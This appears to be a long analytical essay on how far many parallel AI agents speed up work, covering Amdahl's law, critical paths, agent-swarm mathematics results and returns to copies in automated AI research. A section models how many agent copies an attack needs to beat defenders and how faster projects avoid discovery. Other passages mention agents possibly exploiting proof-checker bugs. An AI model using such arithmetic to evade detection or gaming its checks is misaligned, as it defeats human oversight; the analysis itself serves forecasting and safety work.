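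*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested the law on teams of one to five agents, in which every agent ran the same model. Each team had 20 small programming tasks, assigned in advance. When most of the tasks depended on one another, extra agents saved almost no time. When 18 of the 20 were independent, the law's limit for five agents was a speed-up of about 3.6, but the typical speed-up across teams was only 2.2. Teams running GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, while those running Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly below the limit.

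Two decades after Amdahl's paper, Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors. The programs simulated physical systems, and 0.4% to 0.8% of their work was serial. With those shares, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200. Gustafson explained that people with a bigger machine rarely run the same problem on it. They simulate the system in finer detail, which adds parallel work and leaves the serial part about as long as before. If a group of n spends a share s′ of its own running time on serial steps, one worker would need

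s′ + (1 − s′)n

times as long to do the same enlarged job. With s′ at 5% and 10,000 copies, that is about 9,500 times as long.

*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* points out that the two formulas seem to conflict because they define the serial share differently. Amdahl's s is a share of the time one worker would take, and Gustafson's s′ is a share of the time the group takes. In the example, the serial steps take 5% of the group's time but only about 0.0005% of the time one worker would need. Putting that smaller share into Amdahl's formula also gives 9,500.

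A group can therefore complete a far larger task in the same time, even when it can't finish a task of fixed size much sooner. Ten thousand copies can search far more code for weaknesses in a day than one copy, but each weakness may still take hours to understand.

### Total work and the critical path

Amdahl's law treats every step as either completely serial or perfectly divisible. Most projects have more complicated dependencies between steps, so computer scientists describe them with two quantities instead. The total work, T1, is how long one agent would take to do everything. The critical path is the longest chain of steps where each step needs the previous one's result, and its length, T∞, is how long the project would take with unlimited agents.

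A group of n agents needs at least T1/n, because each agent does at most one hour of work per hour, and at least T∞, because nobody can shorten the chain by adding agents. Westrick (2025), in *Lecture 2 Notes*, also gives an upper limit, provided that no agent sits idle while a task is ready to start:

the larger of T1/n and T∞ ≤ time taken ≤ T1/n + T∞

Stony Brook University's *CSE613 lecture 4* credits the upper limit to Graham in 1968 and Brent in 1974. The proof divides the hours into those when all n agents are busy and those when some are idle. The agents can all be busy for at most T1/n hours before the work runs out. When some are idle, the others must already be working on every task that is ready, so the longest remaining chain gets an hour shorter. That can happen for at most T∞ hours.

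A project with 1,000 hours of work and a 40-hour critical path takes 100 agents at most 1,000/100 + 40 = 50 hours, and it takes any number of agents at least 40 hours. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 therefore saves less than ten hours.

MIT's *Handout 8 — Homework 5* gives a slightly tighter upper limit, (T1 − T∞)/n + T∞, which is 49.6 hours here. This is Amdahl's law again, with a serial share of T∞/T1, or 4%. Real groups can take longer, because these formulas assume that agents know which steps depend on which and spend no time on messages.

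The number of busy agents doesn't show how much time a group saves. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models direct groups of subagents, divides the total time of all model and tool calls by the elapsed time. If ten subagents run the same one-hour search at once, that ratio is ten, even though one agent would have finished in the same hour. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training a model to delegate research, therefore reports the length of the critical path, the quality of the answers and the number of tokens alongside the speed-up.

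### What makes steps serial and what can shorten them

Adding more copies of a model can't by itself shorten a critical path, but the copies may be able to shorten it in other ways, which depend on why the steps are serial.

| Cause | Faster inference | Simulation | Speculative work on several branches | Better planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that builds on earlier reasoning | Yes | Rarely | If the next step is predictable | If there is a shorter route |
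| Training runs | Mainly in reinforcement learning | Small models can stand in for large ones | Several runs at once, given enough chips | Fewer runs |
| Physical and biological processes | No | Where it is accurate enough | Several variants at once, given enough equipment | Fewer rounds and earlier starts |
| Waiting for other people | No | Rarely | By preparing for likely replies | Earlier and fewer requests |
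| Integration | Yes | By testing parts before merging them | By trying several merges at once | Yes, through cleaner divisions of work |

**Reasoning.** *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) uses sudoku to show why some reasoning is hard to do in parallel. Several people can fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at once, but in a hard puzzle each square depends on others, so extra people mostly wait. The paper calls a problem parallel if a circuit of manageable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows only like a power of the logarithm of the problem's size. It calls all other problems inherently serial, and argues that these include mathematical question answering and many decisions made in sequence. The argument assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no efficient parallel ones, which is widely believed but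 unproved. It also concerns the hardest cases, whereas many real instances have shortcuts, and an approximate answer may be good enough.

Faster inference reduces the time a chain of reasoning takes. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. At that rate, a chain of a million tokens would take 22 minutes, compared with five and a half hours at 50 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists Ultrafast at three times the standard price for the GPT-6.2 models, rising to six times in March 2027. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost per token and the speed of a single instance. An operator with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more copies and faster ones, and faster ones may be the better purchase for a project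 with a long critical path.

Extra copies can also guess what comes next and start on it early. Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Actions*, had a fast model predict an agent's next step while a slower model or tool was still working on the current one. If the guess was right, the next step was already under way, and if not, the software discarded it. The guesses were right up to 55% of the time, and this cut total time by up to 20%. For a long run of steps, if guessing takes no time and is right with probability p, the share of time saved is

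p / (1 + p)

Even if every guess is correct, the method can at most halve the time taken, because it runs only one step ahead and so completes at most two steps in the time of one.

Guessing several steps ahead removes that limit but needs many more copies. With three guesses at each step, covering the next five steps takes 3^5 = 243 branches. If each guess has a 30% chance of being right and the guesses are independent, at least one of the three is right 66% of the time, but the group predicts all five steps only 12% of the time. These odds are worse if the copies tend to make the same wrong guesses. *Speculate with Memory* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2026) improved the guesses by storing records of earlier tasks. In a repetitive set of simulated household tasks, the estimated time saved rose from about 28% to over 50%. On five less repetitive benchmarks, even the best versions guessed right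 only 17% to 34% of the time.

Both methods exclude steps that the agent can't undo, such as placing an order. In an intrusion, a wrong guess tried on a real system might alert the defender, so an attacker could safely speculate only on a private copy of that system.

Each adjustment to a model's parameters starts from the result of the last one, so training steps must run in order, even though thousands of chips share the arithmetic within each step. Faster inference helps mainly in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them. A group of copies can also test ideas on small models, which train quickly, before starting the large run, though some findings don't carry over to larger models. Training many versions at once replaces several rounds of trial and error with one, but it needs enough chips for all of them.

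**Physical and biological processes.** Cells grow and materials cure at the same rate however fast the model planned the experiment. Simulation can replace some experiments and can run faster than the real process, but it has to be accurate, and checking that usually takes real experiments. Liu and colleagues also argue that accurately simulating many interacting bodies is inherently serial. With enough equipment, a laboratory can test twenty variants in one round instead of one in each of twenty rounds, but this helps only if the experimenters can choose the variants without seeing earlier results.

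**Waiting for other people.** A person may take days to answer a message or approve a purchase. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to projects in which agents do the routine parts and people make the judgements that new problems require. If those judgements are 10% of the work, no number of agents can speed up the project more than tenfold. A group of copies that makes these judgements itself avoids the wait but loses the person's check on its mistakes. When it needs a person's answer, it can send the request early and prepare for the likely replies. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, for example, a shopping assistant guessed what a customer wanted and looked up the information before the customer had finished asking.

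**Integration.** One agent adding 1,000 results one at a time needs 999 steps in a row. If agents add the results in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, they need only ten rounds. Westrick notes that this works only when the grouping doesn't affect the result, and that each part may have to report more than its own answer. For example, suppose two agents each take half of a list and want the largest total they can reach by adding numbers from the start of the list. They can't combine their answers if each reports only the best total for its half, because the best stretch may extend past the middle. They can if each also reports the sum of its whole half. The integrator that Cursor removed from its swarm was a serial step the company had added itself, so removing it shortened the sequence of steps without making any agent faster.

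### Whether "AI 2027" bets against Amdahl's law

In 2025, people disagreed about how much serial steps would slow AI research once AI systems did most of it. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April, came with a forecast that people without AI help would need well over a century to reach superintelligence. The forecast shortened this to a few years by assuming that AI would make research five times as fast once it could do all the coding, 25 times as fast once it surpassed the best researchers, and eventually 2,000 times as fast.

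Steve Newman, in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, replied that such large speed-ups require almost every part of the research to get faster. By Amdahl's formula, a 2,000-fold speed-up is possible only if at most 0.05% of the original work stays at its old pace. One commenter imagined research as 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave no help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would stay at its old pace, which would limit the overall speed-up to 100-fold.

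*AI 2027* had already answered part of this objection by arguing that the amount of slow work isn't fixed. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't run them any faster. Amdahl's law seems to limit the speed-up to a factor of two, but if AI chooses experiments that are each three times as informative, researchers need only a third as many, and progress can triple. Newman accepted that this can happen but doubted that a group could compensate for every bottleneck. He also thought AI would learn to choose experiments well only after it could run them.

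Commenters added that a capable group might avoid slow methods. One compared AI researchers to the inventors of the aeroplane, who did not wait millions of years for evolution to produce a heavier bird. Such researchers could make most of their discoveries on small models and then need only one or two large training runs. Another pointed out that AI workers can be faster as well as more numerous. If AI does the ten stubborn activities no better than people but 30 times faster, the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. This commenter thought the real constraint was computing power for experiments, since a billion fast copies of each of the best mathematicians would surely speed up pure mathematics more than a thousandfold.

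In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman withdrew the objection for the period after each milestone is reached. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had explained that each milestone refers to the AI's weakest relevant skill, so an AI that has reached one has no such bottleneck left. But Newman said this definition might lengthen the estimated time to reach the milestones, and still doubted the largest speed-ups if the supply of chips, real-world data and human experts stayed about the same.

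Amdahl's law therefore still matters for copies of a model that hasn't reached these milestones. If the model is bad at some necessary step, its copies are probably bad at it too, and adding more copies won't speed up that step. Economic models of AI research often represent such limits with a parallelisation penalty, so that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress.

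### When speed decides the outcome

A task with a long critical path is slow but still possible. A group that has to wait six months for a physical process will still finish if nobody interferes. A serial step in a safety argument therefore doesn't prove that a group is unable to cause harm. At most, it shows that the harm will take a certain time, which protects people only if someone uses that time to notice the project and stop it.

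Numbers matter most when a deadline falls between the length of the critical path and the time one agent would need. Suppose the 1,000-hour project with a 40-hour critical path is an attack on a computer system, and the defenders will fix the weakness it relies on after D hours. A group is certain to finish in time if T1/n + T∞ is no more than D, which means it needs at most

n = T1 / (D − T∞)

agents, rounded up. If the fix takes a week, or 168 hours, one agent working for 1,000 hours fails, but eight agents succeed. With a 45-hour deadline, 200 agents are enough. If the defenders need only 36 hours, no number of agents will finish in time unless they find a shorter path.

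Defenders can run many copies too, but some of their steps must also be done in order. Copies can search for weaknesses in parallel, but testing a repair, getting approval and installing it may take days of waiting for people. If both sides have plenty of copies, the result depends on whether real attackers or defenders can finish their sequential steps sooner.

Without a fixed deadline, speed also matters if a project could be discovered at any time. If the chance of discovery is 5% each week, a 20-week project has a 36% chance of finishing undiscovered. If more copies shorten the project to four weeks, that chance rises to 81%, provided the extra activity doesn't make the project easier to notice.

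## Mathematical research by large groups of agents

In September 2026, about 10,000 agents running an unreleased OpenAI model solved a problem about the motion of fluids that mathematicians had failed to solve for roughly 90 years. OpenAI's published account shows how it organised the agents and roughly how much work they did. But OpenAI never gave the problem to one agent working alone, so it is hard to tell how far the success depended on the number of agents.

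### The Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B are that the motion always stays smooth, while C and D are that it can break down even when any outside force on the fluid is smooth.

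The agents could build on a method that people had invented. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces it to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who combine infinitely many well-behaved layers of flow to produce a singularity. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Their flow needed an outside force too irregular to meet the prize's conditions, so the remaining step was to produce a singularity with a smooth force.

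### How OpenAI organised the agents

OpenAI began the work on 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems. Its model was still in training but already significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI divided the agents into groups of different sizes and set them to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message other members of their group.

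For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI suggested statements A and B to some groups and C and D to others, which guarded against every group following the same hunch. Córdoba told Quanta Magazine that ten years ago nobody believed the equations had a singularity. Without the split, copies of a model trained on the older literature might mostly have tried to prove that the motion stays smooth.

OpenAI also tried some easier problems, including whether the Euler equations can develop a singularity with no outside force. Nearly 100 agents worked on this for about 50 hours and showed that a singularity can form. The result surprised OpenAI, which then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution to work from.

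OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance. When a further trained version of the model became available during the run, OpenAI switched the agents to it.

The successful group produced a proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches like spaghetti, spinning ever faster while its total energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, the weaker model, took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it.

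### How much work the agents did

Multiplying the number of agents by the hours gives a rough upper bound on the work.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | Nearly 100 | About 10,000 |
| Elapsed time | About 50 hours | About 88 hours |
| Agent-hours, at most | 5,000 | 880,000 |
| Time for one instance at the same pace | 7 months | 100 years |

The Navier–Stokes figure is probably well above the true one, because the group may not have had 10,000 agents from the start. The Euler result took 50 hours, so OpenAI can't have moved agents to Navier–Stokes in response until the last 38 hours or so. Ten thousand agents working for 38 hours would equal 43 years of work by one instance, plus whatever a smaller group did earlier. Some agents must also have spent time waiting for programs to run or for others to reply. But OpenAI says only that there were "on the order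 of 10,000" agents, so the group could have been somewhat larger.

The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. Divided among 10,000 agents, that is 13 million tokens and 270 messages each. These averages are rough because the totals appear to cover every group that worked on the problem, including those assigned statements A and B. If agents stopped and others replaced them, each wrote less than this on average.

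Thirteen million tokens in 88 hours is about 41 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second, one instance would need 82 years to write all 130 billion. Even in OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, at 750 tokens a second, it would need five and a half years.

The agents wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of what they wrote must have been for their own work. A group of 10,000 agents contains about 50 million possible pairs. If each message went to a single agent, at least 94% of those pairs never exchanged a message. OpenAI did not explain how agents decided whom to contact, or how much of each other's writing they read.

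Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The other 170 billion tokens went to the Euler question and the remaining problems, and OpenAI announced no other solutions at the time.

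### What the run leaves open

Of the four set-ups compared earlier, OpenAI used only coordinated copies. A single instance with the whole budget would have taken far too long. But OpenAI could also have run 10,000 agents that did not communicate with each other, which would have taken another 88 hours and cost a few million dollars. Nobody has published such a test.

Without it, the success might be mostly due to repetition. If one agent working alone had a 1 in 3,000 chance of finding the proof, 10,000 independent agents would have a 96% chance of finding it at least once. The successful group used insights from earlier work, which is some evidence against this explanation. It suggests that sharing results helped, but not that it took 10,000 agents to produce or use those results.

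The change of model makes the comparison even harder, because the newer version may have been able to take a step that the older one could not. If so, a smaller group using the newer model might also have succeeded. People also made several of the most important decisions. They chose to concentrate on Navier–Stokes, supplied the Euler solution and arranged for insights to pass between groups. An orchestrator might have made the same choices, but this run didn't test that.

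A dispute over credit raises the question of what the agents started with. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been using AI models, including OpenAI's, on closely related problems. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had picked up its research direction from their work. Bubeck denied this. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, he said that OpenAI's model had solved Euler by totally different means and that nobody had prompted it with the pair's work. The model's Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. OpenAI says it did not access the pair's data, but it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

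Any such help would mean that the problem was easier for this model than it looked. The rumour alone was useful, because it suggested that problems of this kind were within reach. But one agent could have benefited from the help or the rumour as much as 10,000 could, so the dispute has little bearing on what the extra agents contributed.

In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes on 20 November. OpenAI's proof had been public for over two months by then, so Buckmaster and Alpöge's success doesn't show that they could have solved the original problem without it.

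### Results from smaller groups and single prompts

A much smaller run in August 2026 produced a substantial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero), which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. It states that all the zeros that matter for this lie on one vertical line. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt a proof. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When the employee told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they proved that at least 67.2% of those zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%.

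The two attempts do not fairly compare one agent with many, because the second came after the first had failed and ran longer. But a fair test would be practical. Both sessions together used 31 million output tokens (about a four-thousandth of the Navier–Stokes total), and one instance could write 31 million in a week.

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 suggests even less need for large groups of agents. The company published 722 manuscripts at once. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) ranks the release among the most important events in the history of mathematics. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore solved or made progress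 on about 9% of them with very little human direction.

One manuscript concerned the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

One prompt can involve many instances, since software can start hundreds of subagents from a single request. If OpenAI did use one instance per problem, the release is a case of many copies doing separate tasks, and it shows that instances working alone can settle a good number of open questions. It would not show that one instance could have solved Navier–Stokes, because most of the 4,000 problems were presumably easier, and the model still made no reported progress on about nine in ten of them.

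Google DeepMind used a team of agents to prove one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions about the statistics of objects in number theory called class groups. It posted the result on 2 December. Radar Digital (December 2026) reported that the agents ran an internal version of Gemini 4, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. The proof alone can't show whether one agent with the same guidance would have succeeded.

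### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, written with Claude. It would be the most interesting case for comparing many copies with one, but Alpöge has not published how many instances worked on it or how they divided the work. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, which describes close collaboration between a human expert and the model. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude to a suitable version of the real problem. Claude then suggested the decisive step and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me near the finish line".

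The size of the proof gives some indirect evidence. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts it at about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used to prove larger ones). Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks, which averages about 20,000 theorems and lemmas a day. If a line of Lean takes 20 tokens, one instance at 50 tokens a second would need 79 days to write the finished code alone, without any thinking or failed attempts.

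Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the speed of the work. The blogger spent $1,300 on AI subscriptions for a much smaller result and guessed that Alpöge used at least 1,000 times as much computing. The post also points out that an unpublished prose draft of more than 250,000 pages could not fit into one context, so some system must have split it and retrieved earlier results when Claude needed them.

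Alpöge therefore probably used many instances, at least to write the code. But a few very fast instances could have written it in time, and the main ideas may have come from a single long conversation. Until Alpöge or Anthropic publishes the details, the proof is strong evidence of what the model can do with expert guidance, but only weak evidence of how many instances worked on it.

### Why mathematics suits large groups

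A failed proof does little harm, and Lean reliably verifies even enormous proofs. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, although some other checks took many hours. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct, because several checkers accepted the proof and two tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. A group can therefore safely use results that are too long for any person or single context to take in.

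This depends on the checkers having no flaws that would let a false proof pass. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people using AI found a burst of bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026. Some users worried that agents would exploit such a bug instead of doing the proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. In response, Breitner wrote a checker with a proof of its correctness, and the Lean community used it to check the Riemann proof.

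Informal mathematics offers less protection against errors. Only about 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project (November 2026), and OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error.

Lemmas make the work easy to divide among agents. An agent that uses a lemma needs only its statement, so a thousand-line proof may add only a line or two to the next agent's context. A proved lemma also stays true whatever the other agents do, whereas a change to one file of working code can break another, as often happened with Cursor's agents.

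Agents can use a lemma before anyone has proved it. Lean lets them mark a gap in a proof with "sorry" and carry on, provided that someone fills the gap later. Suppose a proof needs ten lemmas, each of which relies on the one before and takes a day to prove. One agent needs ten days to prove them all. If an orchestrator first writes out all ten statements, ten agents can work at the same time, each treating the previous lemma as established. They then need one day, plus the time it takes to write the statements.

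In August 2026, Anthropic used Claude agents working in parallel to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. The agents wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them, and they finished in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

The agents had good reason to check the statements first. If each of ten statements has a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only 35% of the time. A single false statement can waste the work that relies on it. Mathematicians had already published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that shows which intermediate results are true, but on an open problem, nobody knows in advance which ones are true or which would help.

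A group of agents can sometimes rule out bad ideas with little work, even though a proof checker can't judge whether an unfinished idea is promising. In Anthropic's attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, the orchestrator did almost no mathematics itself. It sent each subagent a written brief that named a target and listed earlier reports to read. The brief also required a control case, a function similar to the zeta function for which the hypothesis is known to fail. If an argument would prove the hypothesis for that function too, it must contain a mistake, so a subagent could discard a tempting idea without turning it into a complete proof.

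Passing this kind of test doesn't show that an idea will lead to a useful result, so someone still has to choose which ideas get more agents. In the Navier–Stokes run, OpenAI's staff made that choice after seeing the Euler solution.

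## Automated AI research and the returns to more copies

Agents that do AI research need computing power to train and test models as well as to reason, so extra copies compete with their own experiments for chips. Agents that prove theorems need it only to reason and check their proofs. How much the extra copies add to AI research matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from advanced AI, says this is why it studies recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI.

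### The parallelisation penalty

Economists often describe research with a formula of this form:

g = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for AI can mean how much a model can do with a given amount of computing. The growth rate of A is g, the amount of research labour is L, and c is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. The exponent λ measures how much extra workers add at any one time. Doubling the workers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1 and has no effect if λ is 0.

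With λ = 0.4, 50 times as many workers make progress 50^0.4 ≈ 4.8 times as fast, so the parallelisation penalty is roughly a factor of ten. Doubling the rate of progress takes 5.7 times as many workers, and a tenfold increase takes 316 times as many.

The penalty applies to adding copies, but not to making them faster. A researcher who thinks 50 times as fast can take 50 consecutive steps in the time a normal researcher takes one, without having to coordinate with anyone. At λ = 0.4, running 50 times as many copies is therefore worth about as much as making the existing copies five times as fast.

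### Where estimates of λ come from

The figure of 0.4 comes from the comments on Greenblatt and Lifland's 2025 post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. The commenter called it about the harshest penalty they had heard of. They believed it came from studies of software engineering but didn't name any, so it is better read as a pessimistic example than as a measurement.

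History is a less direct guide to λ than it seems. If technology grows at a steady rate while research labour also grows, the extra labour must be just making up for ideas getting harder to find. In the formula, L^λ then rises as fast as A^β, which gives

λ / β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

Suppose the quality of AI algorithms doubles every year and research effort doubles every two years. The ratio of their growth rates is 2, which fits λ = 0.4 with β = 0.2 just as well as λ = 0.8 with β = 0.4. Having 50 times as many workers would make progress 4.8 times as fast in the first case and 23 times as fast in the second.

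Even a good estimate of λ for people might be wrong for copies. When a company hires quickly, the later recruits are often less able than the first, so extra workers look less useful than they would if all were equally able, as copies of one model are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds that new copies can start with the same knowledge and context as existing ones, without years of education, and presumably won't leave to found competitors.

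But copies share their biases. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Copies are currently much less varied than a human team, though training could eventually make them more varied. So λ could be higher or lower for copies than for people, and developers may be able to change it.

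### The slow corporations argument

Greenblatt and Lifland try to make up for the shortage of data by comparing three imaginary companies. NormalCorp resembles a large AI developer of the near future. SlowCorp has fewer researchers and only a week to work. At AutomatedCorp, AI does all the research, with 200,000 copies running at 50 times human speed.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
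| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of researchers | All at today's median | A mix, after rapid hiring | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The three companies have different numbers of chips so that each can do the same total amount of computing. Greenblatt and Lifland expect NormalCorp to need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If so, the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies progress by at least ten. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar, so it should also multiply progress by at least ten, and their best guess is around 20.

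Each step multiplies working time by about 50, but the workforce grows fivefold in the first and fiftyfold in the second. Greenblatt and Lifland chose these numbers to allow for a penalty that gets worse as groups grow. The numbers roughly fit a λ of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second, which makes the gain from extra workers about equal in both (5^0.7 = 3.1 and 50^0.3 = 3.2). AutomatedCorp's speed then multiplies its effective labour by 50 and its extra copies multiply it by only 3.2, for a total factor of 160 before counting the higher quality of the researchers. A guess of 20 therefore already assumes that a fixed supply of chips prevents most of the gain.

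Several commenters doubted that the two steps are alike. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary large training run in its week. One commenter argued that it would fail mainly because developers have built their methods around the current ratio of people to chips. A company that had always had few researchers would have automated more of its experiments and designed much shorter training runs. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore doesn't correspond to any advantage for AutomatedCorp, and the comparison exaggerates what automation would add.

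Greenblatt and Lifland anticipated a related objection. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but one with a hundred times as much grows little more, because land becomes the limit. They doubt that AI research has such a narrow balance, because the computing used for it has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system, and additional computing has stayed useful. A commenter replied that the limit might be the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, a number that did not grow over that period. Many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, but some carry over, including the transformer, the design behind most current language models.

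Another commenter thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely than a twentyfold one, because 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the copies no longer lack variety. That assumption is generous for copies of a current model, which often make the same mistakes.

The argument is most useful as a check on consistency. Someone who thinks SlowCorp would be crippled but AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why extra labour stops helping at about the level human researchers happen to provide. The argument can't establish whether the right factor is 5 or 50, since it starts from a guess about an imaginary company.

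### Feedback and the supply of chips

Once AI does all the research, better algorithms also increase the amount of research labour, because the same chips can run more copies. If L is proportional to A, the formula becomes

g = constant × A^(λ − β)

Progress accelerates if λ/β is above 1, because each improvement brings the next one sooner, and slows down if it is below 1. The historical ratio is therefore evidence about whether progress will accelerate, even though λ can't be determined from it alone.

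Forethought, a research organisation, found that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. It concludes that the feedback from AI improving AI is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. The first systems able to fully automate AI research could then produce far more advanced ones within months, even with a fixed supply of chips.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

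Forethought examines two obstacles. A fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and training each new generation of models could take months. Forethought expects both to slow progress but considers neither decisive. Better algorithms ease the first obstacle because they reduce the compute needed for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. In Greenblatt and Lifland's scenario, 100 H100 chips could train a model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in a week. Better algorithms help much less if researchers learn only from experiments near the size of the largest models, since those would still need most of the chips.

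Copies and experiments both need chips. Suppose progress is proportional to L^0.4 × K^0.6, where L is the number of copies and K is the computing used for experiments, and a developer can use any chip for either purpose. The best split then gives 40% of the chips to copies and 60% to experiments. Giving the copies 80% doubles their number but leaves only a third as much computing for experiments, and progress falls by about a third. The exponents are only an illustration, but under any formula of this kind, extra copies eventually slow research by taking chips from experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the copies use a fifth of the chips.

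### Trammell's limit on useful labour

In the standard formula, a developer with enough researchers can make progress as fast as it likes. At λ = 0.4, about 630 billion times as many researchers would make a year's progress in ten minutes. Trammell finds this implausible. A robot factory's productivity won't double in ten minutes no matter how many of today's engineers join it, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

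Trammell therefore sets effective research equal to the smaller of the labour available and the amount of labour that current "parallelization technology" can use. This technology includes anything that helps people or agents divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. Examples are software that coordinates teams of agents and an accurate simulator of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once. Beyond that limit, more copies add nothing until someone improves the technology.

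AI research has such a limit because training runs and experiments involve serial steps, and because agents have to avoid duplicating plans, learn from one another's results and spread themselves across promising directions. Copies may be much easier to coordinate than people, so the limit could jump when AI takes over the research. It would still be finite, and raising it further would take more research.

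What happens next depends on how fast the limit rises:

| Growth of the limit | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research labour | The standard model still holds |
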